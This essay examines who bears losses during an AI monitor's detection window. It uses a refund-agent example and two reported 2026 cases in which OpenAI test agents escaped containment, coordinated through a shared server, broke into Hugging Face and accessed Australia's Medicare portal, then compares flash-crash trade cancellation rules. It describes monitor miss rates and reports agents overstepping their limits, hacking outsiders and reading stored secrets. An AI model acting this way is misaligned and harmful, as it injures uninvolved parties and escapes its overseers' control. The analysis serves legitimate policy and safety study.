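# Who bears the harm done before an AI monitor steps in

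## The detection window and where its losses fall by default

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by sending email, moving money, editing files or operating other companies' software. Agents usually work for a person who does not watch each step, and they sometimes get things wrong. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists several cases: a Replit coding agent deleted a production database (the live database a business runs on), an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta, and OpenAI agents that had escaped containment attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

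Companies guard against misbehaviour by AI agents partly with monitors, which are automated systems that watch an agent's actions and raise an alarm or block them. Monitors take time to react, and so do the people who answer their alarms. The detection window is the time from the start of the misbehaviour to the intervention that stops it. The loss that builds up in this window may fall on a customer, a bystander, the company that put the agent to work (the deployer), the company that trained the model (the developer) or an insurer. Most of the rules that decide who bears it are older than AI. These rules also affect behaviour, because a company that expects to pay for losses caused by a slow alarm has a reason to buy a faster one.

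### Checking before and checking after

Some monitors inspect an action before it runs. They can block it, rewrite it or, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes, escalate it. If they catch a bad action at this stage, there is no detection window. Other monitors read the record of what the agent has already done. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' behaviour, says that these later checks examine side effects as well as the agent's output, and help with repair.

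The problem with such a monitor is its catch rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. The monitor doesn't check harmless actions such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. Most other actions go to a second model, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and judges whether the user authorised them. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

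Fifty-two is a small sample, so the true miss rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger (a deletion, say) but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A monitor that misreads an instruction once will probably misread it the same way again, so an agent can repeat the same error for hours. If misses were independent, the agent would get past a monitor with this miss rate five times in a row only about once in 7,000 tries.

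The usual objection to checking every action in advance is that it slows the agent down. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) rejects a check at every tool call because the delays would add up, and instead judges the agent's work once, just before the final reply reaches the user. That check can hold back a bad reply but can't reverse a payment the agent has already made. The delay from checking in advance can be short, however. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record of them. A delay that short is realistic for fixed rules, such as a ban on refunds above a set sum, but judging what a user meant requires another model and takes longer.

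Checks after the fact vary widely in how soon they come. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for incidents after every completed step. One rule, for example, checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no others remain exposed and abandons the task. The system then writes a new rule to block similar plans. It detected over 90% of incidents in tests on three types of agent. But the agent itself does the checking, so the method looks better suited to catching honest mistakes than to catching an agent that hides what it does. Other monitors check only once every several steps while the agent keeps working, and *Cadence* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that a severe error can become unrecoverable before such a check finishes.

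### From onset to notice

An incident has five stages: onset, when the misbehaviour starts; alarm, when a monitor flags it; triage, when someone works out what the alarm means; intervention, which stops the agent; and notice, when the people affected learn what happened. Notice can come days or months after intervention.

An invented example shows what each stage costs. An online marketplace uses an agent to handle refunds, and each refund comes out of the seller's account. At 9:00 one morning, the agent starts refunding goods that nobody has returned, five a minute at $40 each, or $200 a minute. The alarm sounds at 9:30. Staff first suspect a busy day after a holiday and don't decide that the refunds are wrong until 10:30. Finding someone with the authority to switch off the agent takes another 15 minutes. The marketplace tells the sellers a day later. By then their payments have begun to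 bounce, and bank charges have been adding $100 an hour since the agent stopped.

| Stage | Time | Wrong refunds so far | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 9:00 | 0 | $0 |
| Alarm | 9:30 | 150 | $6,000 |
| Triage ends | 10:30 | 450 | $18,000 |
| Intervention | 10:45 | 525 | $21,000 |
| Notice | 10:45 next day | 525 | $23,400 |

The loss is *r*(*a* + *g* + *s*) + *hn*, where *r* is the loss per minute while the agent runs, and *a*, *g* and *s* are the minutes taken to raise the alarm, triage it and stop the agent. The hourly cost of not knowing is *h*, and the number of hours until notice is *n*. Halving the time to the alarm would have saved $3,000, and halving the triage time would have saved $6,000.

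Different people control these delays. If the marketplace bought its monitor from another firm, that firm influences *a*. The marketplace's own staff control *g* and *s*, and its managers and lawyers probably decide *n*. So "the AI was caught too late" can mean that the monitor was a bad product, that the office was understaffed or that someone decided to keep quiet.

Nian and colleagues have a measure for part of this interval, audit detection latency, which is the time from a violation to the determination that it occurred. It covers onset to the end of triage, but not the time needed to stop the agent and tell people. Their work also shows why triage can be slow. If the log lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events it contains. For example, if the marketplace's log records each refund but not the return it was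 issued for, staff cannot tell the wrong refunds from the right ones. They must either stop all refunds or let them all continue while they look for evidence elsewhere.

### How harm behaves over time

The loss from the refunds grows at a roughly constant rate, so each minute saved prevents about the same amount. In other cases the harm accelerates, for example when an agent passes its error to other agents that act on it.

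Some harm is complete at the agent's first action. Nian and colleagues describe a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email containing information it should have withheld. The recipient reports it the next day. Even if a monitor had raised the alarm one second after the email was sent, the recipient would still have had it. This is why *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) repeats the advice that stepping in before an action is often safer than filtering afterwards. The harm from deleting a database is also immediately complete if there is no backup.

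A harm can also continue after the agent has stopped, because nobody knows there is anything to repair. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. The upload takes a moment, but the token keeps working for anyone who finds it until its owner cancels it, which the owner will not do without hearing about the upload. False entries in a person's file can also go on doing harm unnoticed. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that someone whom a system has wrongly profiled bears the harm and may never learn why. The date that matters for such harms is when the affected person is notified, because losses can keep mounting even if the company stops its agents quickly.

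Darapaneni and colleagues also propose calculating expected harm by multiplying the probability of failure, the value at risk, the agent's authority to make changes on its own, and the number of further steps before anyone catches the failure. They present this formula as a way of thinking, without measured values. Only the last factor depends on the detection window. For the misdirected email, that factor is already as small as it can be, so the deployer has to reduce the other factors, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the agent writes to anyone outside the company. A liability rule that rewards quick detection would do little for the person whose data the email disclosed.

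### Who might pay

In the example, the sellers lose first. As users of the marketplace, they have a contract that may or may not promise them their money back. The losses then reach outsiders, people who are harmed but have no contract with either the developer or the deployer. One seller's payment to a packaging firm bounces, for instance, and the firm has to borrow to pay its staff. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a similar real case. An Australian man left it to his AI agent to get him into a fitness class that was already full, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took the place of someone who had already booked.

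The loss could move from these people to the marketplace as deployer, to the developer of the model, or to the supplier of the monitor. An insurer pays if one of them has bought cover for this kind of event. The public pays when the agent damages a government system, or when the state helps victims whom nobody else can compensate. That last case is a real possibility because damages can never exceed what the company at fault is able to pay, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

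*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act on people's accounts, suggests placing responsibility on whoever is best positioned to prevent, monitor or control the risk. It would make the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agent's instructions and for missing logs, and the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. The principle is sensible but gives no single answer for a detection window, where one firm may control the alarm and another the off switch. Drawing on the economics of accident law, Darapaneni and colleagues add that where several parties can each reduce the risk, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. Dividing the loss by stage would meet that concern, at least on paper, but everyone would need to know what happened at each stage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026),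 in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that cloud providers, model developers and the platforms that host models share little information with one another about risks.

### The loss stays put unless a rule moves it

Appearing on that list does not oblige anyone to pay. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a loss stays by default with whoever suffers it, unless some rule gives a reason for moving it to someone else. The traditional defence is that moving a loss makes the new bearer poorer by the same amount, that courts are expensive, and that nearly all useful activity puts somebody at risk. After the refund error, then, the sellers bear the $23,400 loss until they can point to a contract, a statute or a rule of liability that shifts the loss to someone else.

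Two liability rules matter most. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while under strict liability it pays for harm it caused whether or not it took care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives a driver who looks at a phone and causes a fatal collision as a standard example of negligence. Neither rule depends on a contract. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to people, including strangers, whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage.

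The marketplace's share of the loss can differ widely between negligence and strict liability. Suppose the marketplace took proper care in launching the agent and choosing the monitor, but its triage took 60 minutes when a competent team would have needed 20. Reasonable care would have saved 40 minutes, or $8,000, so under negligence the marketplace bears that amount. The sellers bear the other $13,000 that the agent paid out before it stopped, because even a careful company would have lost it. Under strict liability, the marketplace would bear the whole $21,000. So even when negligence law works as intended, the victims bear the losses from the unavoidable part of every detection window.

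The packaging firm's position looks worse because its loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage, and the Congressional Research Service notes that American courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims of that kind. Strict liability is unlikely to help the firm soon either. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely under current US law to impose it on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, issued a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its conclusion that existing rules, including contract, negligence and product liability, can largely deal with these harms. *AI liability clarified?* (2026) adds that the Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually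 be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee.

### Four aims for a rule

The Congressional Research Service lists at least three purposes for tort law, the body of law on wrongful injury: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it. A good rule for the detection window has slightly different aims. It should compensate people for what they lost and encourage fast detection, a form of deterrence that shortens the window. It should also leave injured parties a reason to mitigate, meaning to keep their own losses from growing. And it should bring about prompt disclosure, because people can't cancel a leaked token or stop a bad payment until they know about the problem.

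These aims can conflict. A seller who notices odd debits at 9:20 could call the marketplace ten minutes before the monitor reacts, but a seller who is certain of full repayment has little reason to call. Sellers who must bear the whole loss will watch their accounts closely, but they cannot switch off the agent. Telling sellers at the first alarm would give them the most time to protect themselves, but it would also frighten them whenever the alarm is false.

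The sharpest conflict is between disclosure and compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, and without knowing that, cannot sue the developer. A company that must repay victims who find out therefore saves money whenever a victim does not. The marketplace's day of silence cost the sellers $2,400 in bank charges, but it may have cost the marketplace less than any other part of the incident.

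## Two recorded detection windows: Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

Two incidents from 2026 are documented in enough detail to measure each stage of the detection window. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in each case, and neither victim had agreed to take part in a test. Having OpenAI as a customer gave Hugging Face no say over the agents, so it was in practice an outsider.

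### Two alerts before the breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment, without the safeguards of its public products, because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents went looking for answers outside the test, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

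| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the open internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, a second alert leads to a partial shutdown |
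| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's source code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitor raises a third alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
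| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents in the May incidents were in training, and their tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Some created files on Hugging Face's site on 26 May, but OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. The agents' habits did carry over to the research model behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI trained while agents could pass messages and reach the internet through the shared server.

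The alert of 27 June came within about a day of agents taking administrator control of that server. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test, which left the agents in control of the server for another eight days. OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that an agent probing a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing what the test asks. Whether the advice fell short of reasonable care is a question for negligence law.

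An outage ended those eight days. The agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July, and the people trying to restore it found unauthorised accounts and altered settings. They took the server offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 the next morning, less than six hours after opening a security incident. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

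OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' messages, or did not see why they mattered. The responders of 27 June had already found the messages, but the people who needed that information to decide whether to restart didn't have it.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI intervened on 5 July, it closed the route it had found, but the agents discovered another within about a day of the restart. An earlier stop followed by the same sort of repair might only have made the attack happen sooner. To prevent it, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests off until somebody understood what the agents were doing together, which could have taken weeks.

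### The breach and who stopped it

The attack on Hugging Face's own systems began early on a Saturday. Within half an hour of the first disclosure, the agents had shared working credentials with one another. They ran their first command on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 that day and had a key to the company's private network by 20:18. They obtained database credentials on Sunday and the source code early on Monday, 44 hours after the attack began. If someone had cut the agents off at noon on Saturday, Hugging Face would still have had to replace credentials, but its code would have stayed private.

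Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company discovered the break-in "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or soon after, at least two days into the attack. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate security signals from noise, flagged the break-in. Staff then closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. OpenAI's record of the intrusion ends on 13 July.

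In the Hugging Face case, the victim closed the detection window, but it couldn't switch off the agents, which kept running at OpenAI for another six days. On 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally exposed the agents concerned OpenAI's own network. It sounded at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders started stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that interval, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, belonging to OpenAI. They also solved one of the test's tasks at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began. (The summary of OpenAI's report puts the first containment measures on 20 July, while its detailed list of events has them starting on the 19th.)

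At first nobody at OpenAI connected the alert with Hugging Face. Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, but it had already cancelled two of them as part of its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, so they needed each other's information to work out who was responsible.

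The intervention continued after 19 July. OpenAI reported that all work with this family of research models was shut down by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, it found one more version still running. The length of the window therefore depends on whose exposure is being measured. It ended on 13 July for Hugging Face, but the end could be as late as 29 July for the next company the agents might have attacked.

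### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident began when OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, and searched its internal files.

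Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The access took place between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time. Many accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in UTC.

No alarm led anyone to intervene at the time of the Medicare access. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of billions of old training and test runs. Its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI's statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also places the access in June and the review after the Hugging Face incident, and Gibson's account of the statement dates the discovery to mid-August.

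OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the victim. Its email reached Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the access by Australian dates. (Some reports say 84 days because they combine the UTC date of the access with the Australian date of the email.) Throughout those 29 days, the agency was unaware of a flaw in its server that OpenAI knew about and that anyone else who discovered it could have used.

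OpenAI says it waited so that it could finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its early findings. Waiting has some merit, because an early warning may be wrong and can send an agency's staff after the wrong problem. But the email OpenAI eventually sent was five paragraphs long, and it said OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Unless OpenAI corrected this privately, Services Australia spent 18 days with a false reassurance about whether it needed to change its passwords and keys.

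The government also added delays. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email at 2:12 pm on Friday 11 September, about 35 hours after it arrived, and began assessing it. Initial checks on the flaw followed on Monday. The cybersecurity team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the *Guardian*.

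The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, even though the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the email. By 24 September, NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) had reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took too long to reveal it. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling the situation "obviously unacceptable". Those criticisms are fair, but OpenAI's silence explains only part of the delay before the public knew.

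### Where the time went

The stages of the two windows compare as follows, counting from the first confirmed access to each victim's internal data.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's discovery | 8 days 7 hours, to the alert of 19 July | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to the start of intervention | 5 hours 34 minutes | No intervention while the agent was active |
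| OpenAI's discovery to notice to the victim | About a day | At least 29 days |
| Notice to the victim to public announcement | About a day | About two weeks |

The Hugging Face column makes OpenAI's response look quicker than it was, because it leaves out everything before 11 July. OpenAI took 22 days from the 27 June alert to stop the tests for good, including a pause of about two days. A better monitor would have made little difference, because most of the 22 days followed from decisions by people who already had evidence. They let the tests continue on 27 June and restarted them on 7 July.

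In the Medicare case, detection was the slowest stage, taking up to 65% of the time between the access and OpenAI's email. The remaining 35% or more passed after OpenAI had discovered the access but before it told the agency. This second delay seems harder to excuse, because searching billions of old runs is difficult, whereas a short warning to an agency with a vulnerable server could go out the same afternoon. The agency then took five days, including a weekend, to triage the warning.

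OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. It aims for monitors that check models' written reasoning and actions to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff who receive a serious alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the test running.

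If the new limits had applied to the alert on 19 July, responders would have paused the tests by about 13:03, roughly four and a half hours earlier than they did. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, so OpenAI would probably not have lost them. The earlier pause would not have helped Hugging Face, whose losses had occurred six days before. The same limits would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack if they had applied to the 27 June alert, although it is still unclear what would have happened after a restart.

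OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made this judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and an alarm had also reached people at OpenAI in June. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically when staff do not answer, which would remove at least one cause of delay.

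Hugging Face made a similar repair, and a serious signal now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The attack ran over a weekend, so this wording may mean that weekend cover had been weak, though the company does not say so. Hugging Face first tried to examine the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A smaller victim without the hardware or staff to do this would have spent longer in triage, and the damage might have kept growing in the meantime.

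### The damage and who has paid

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of them. They downloaded four private collections of source code and took production credentials, including dozens of access keys for other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. On 16 July it was still checking whether the attack had affected partner or customer data.

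The costs that followed are hard to estimate. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. It reported the incident to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, a small task for a very large number of people. Other outsiders were involved without choosing to be. The agents used an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI does not name, and they broke into an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running. OpenAI found no further harm to the unnamed company, and Modal confirmed that its platform was intact.

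OpenAI also had expenses and losses. It rebuilt much of the affected research system, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and outside lawyers, and gave up using a research model and others derived from it. According to the headline of an earlier post linked in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day. If that figure is right, 200 days of review would cost over $100 million.

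Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described "good conversations" with OpenAI in a CNN interview. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took Delangue to be hinting that the company is too small to fight a leading AI developer in court.

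The $100 million does not seem to be a claim for damages. Its stated purpose in the CNN interview was to help Hugging Face's community build defences against cyberattacks, and the reports do not link the sum to the company's losses. The request for records may matter more to anyone seeking compensation. Hugging Face can see what the agents did on its own machines, but OpenAI holds the evidence of when they started, what they copied elsewhere and which warnings it received. OpenAI has published much of that history voluntarily. If the agents belonged to a less forthcoming company, the victim might never learn of an alert two weeks before the attack.

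In Australia, the model ran commands on the Medicare portal, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that Albanese said the same about personal information. The review also found activity on three other government sites. In the least serious case, the agents appear to have obtained only already public material. By 10 October, Bot Mutiny had reported that OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth site.

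Most of the cost to Australia has been publicly funded staff time. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to confirm the flaw, and the government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and committed money for cyber defences and a local response team. This may be worth more to Australia than a refund of its expenses, but it is a voluntary payment towards future protection that OpenAI offered under heavy political pressure. A private firm with the same losses could not count on a similar offer, because it would have no prime minister to complain on its behalf.

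In Australia, official scrutiny has progressed further than compensation. The government opened an investigation in September. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Anthropic told the same committee that a review of its records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

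In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Dedicated AI safety legislation is due in 2027. A reporting duty with a short deadline could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

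## Cancelling trades: stock exchange rules after the 2010 flash crash

Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody could take back the source code that the agents had copied. A share trade is easier to undo. At first it is little more than matching entries in two brokers' records, and the exchange can strike out both. Traders call this busting or breaking a trade. The seller gets the shares back, the buyer gets the money back, and the exchange treats the trade as if it had never happened.

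American stock exchanges have detailed rules on when to cancel trades. They rewrote these rules after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading drove hundreds of prices to absurd levels for a few minutes. The exchanges had to decide afterwards whose losses to reverse, and their decision caused losses for some other traders.

### How an exchange cancels a trade

A trade normally stands, even if one side regrets it. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the federal futures and stock market regulators, describes an exception for trades priced so far from the market that the two sides cannot realistically have agreed to them. The exchanges call these trades "clearly erroneous".

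A broker that wants a trade cancelled must ask the exchange within 30 minutes of the trade, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011). An exchange can also open a review itself. An official chooses a reference price, usually the last sale before the disputed trade, and measures how far the disputed price is from it. Under the rules in force in early 2010, the exchange could cancel the trade if the gap was at least 10% for a share priced at $25 or less, 5% for one above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for one above $50.

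The official should generally decide within 30 minutes of detecting the error or, in extraordinary circumstances, before trading opens the next day. A broker who disagrees can appeal to a panel, but the exchange can rule out appeals when the error affects so many trades that the market needs a final decision at once.

The short deadlines protect people who have made further trades believing the first one would stand. They cause trouble when an error takes days to find. In June 2010, several brokerage firms' accounts received ten times the correct number of a type of US Bancorp preferred share. For three days the shares traded at about $80 instead of about $800. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced on 23 July that those trades would stand. Four days later it reversed that decision, under a new interpretation that let it treat several days of trading on the same false information as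 one event. This spared the sellers a loss of roughly $720 a share, but buyers had waited more than five weeks to learn whether they owned the shares.

### The crash and the placeholder quotes

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2 pm in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 1.5%, as Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told the Senate banking committee. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

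MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of the regulators' final report, which gives this order a central part in the crash. The company used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

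The Dow hit its low at 2:47, more than 9% below the previous day's close. By then many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had stopped trading, because their systems paused automatically when prices moved too far. This left some shares with only placeholder quotes, known as stub quotes. Exchange rules required certain firms, called market makers, to quote prices to buy and sell throughout the day. A market maker that did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent.

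Nobody expected those offers to attract a seller. But many investors had left orders to sell at whatever price was available, and when the serious offers ran out, their orders went through at a cent. Offers for shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's instead jumped, trading at almost $100,000 each. By about 3 pm, most prices were back to normal.

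After the market closed, the exchanges met with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers. They agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The CFTC and SEC count 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. More than two-thirds of these securities were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices.

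The Chicago futures exchange that received the $4.1 billion order cancelled no trades. Its owner, CME Group (2010), reported that none of its customers had complained of a mistaken trade. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. This pause probably did more good than the stock exchanges' decision after the close to cancel trades, because it came while the price was still falling.

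### A $40 share

To see how the 60% rule divided the losses, suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40, collapsed, and recovered to $39 by the end of the afternoon. The cut-off is 60% below $40, or $16.

One investor sold at $15. The exchange cancels the sale, so the investor gets back a share worth $39 and has lost almost nothing. Another investor sold at $17 a minute earlier and ends up far worse off, despite getting a higher price. That price is above the cut-off, so the sale stands and the investor loses $23 a share against the reference price.

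The buyer in the $15 sale had already resold the share at $30. The resale stands, because $30 is well above $16, but the exchange has cancelled the purchase. The buyer has sold a share it never owned and must buy a replacement at $39, which turns an apparent profit of $15 into a loss of $9. This is a reliance loss, because the buyer acted on a transaction that an authority later cancelled.

Cancellation costs this buyer $24 a share. The first $15 is only a lost windfall, and few people would feel sorry for a trader who paid $15 for a $40 share. The other $9 is harder to justify, because the buyer made no error and helped slow the fall by buying when almost nobody else would. The rule took nothing from whoever caused the bad price. Some futures exchanges instead let mistaken trades stand and can make the party in error pay for the losses.

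FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchanges let many more badly priced trades stand than they cancelled. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, fell by 36% to $39.37 and were back above $60 about a minute after their low. Anyone who sold at the bottom had no remedy, because the fall was too small for the trade to be cancelled. In exchange-traded funds alone, the CFTC and SEC's figures include about 21,700 trades at prices between 10% and 60% below the 2:40 level. If these trades were spread evenly within each ten-point range, the sellers received roughly $60 million less than they would have at the 2:40 prices.

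### Objections to the 60% line

The rules set minimum thresholds of 3% to 10%, depending on the price and number of securities involved. Exchanges could choose a higher figure, but the rules did not specify 60%. The CFTC and SEC call 60% "relatively high" and say that exchanges typically chose 10% to 20% for ordinary errors in one or a few securities.

Some commenters on the later reforms complained that the system was arbitrary. In an order printed in the Federal Register (2010), the SEC criticized it because investors could not see how the exchanges had arrived at the percentage. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that discussion about the percentage had delayed the announcement of which trades would be cancelled.

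There are arguments for a high threshold in a crash, but they support one announced in advance. The exchanges chose theirs when they could already see which trades it would cancel and who had made them. One argument is that a price 20% below the last sale may be a mistake if it affects one share on a quiet morning, but on 6 May the whole market was falling and some people were willing to sell at a deep discount. Another is that cancelling more trades would have left more buyers with reliance losses, at least where they had resold at prices the exchanges accepted.

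The regulators also found that the possibility of cancellation discouraged people from trading. When firms' systems paused at about 2:45, their staff had to decide whether to restart them. In interviews, they cited worries including faulty price data, their own risk limits and the volume of orders. They also feared that exchanges would cancel some of their trades and leave them with only half of a balanced position. A firm that buys a falling share often sells something similar at the same time, so that it doesn't lose money if the whole market drops. If an exchange cancels the purchase, only the sale is left, and the firm loses money when prices recover.

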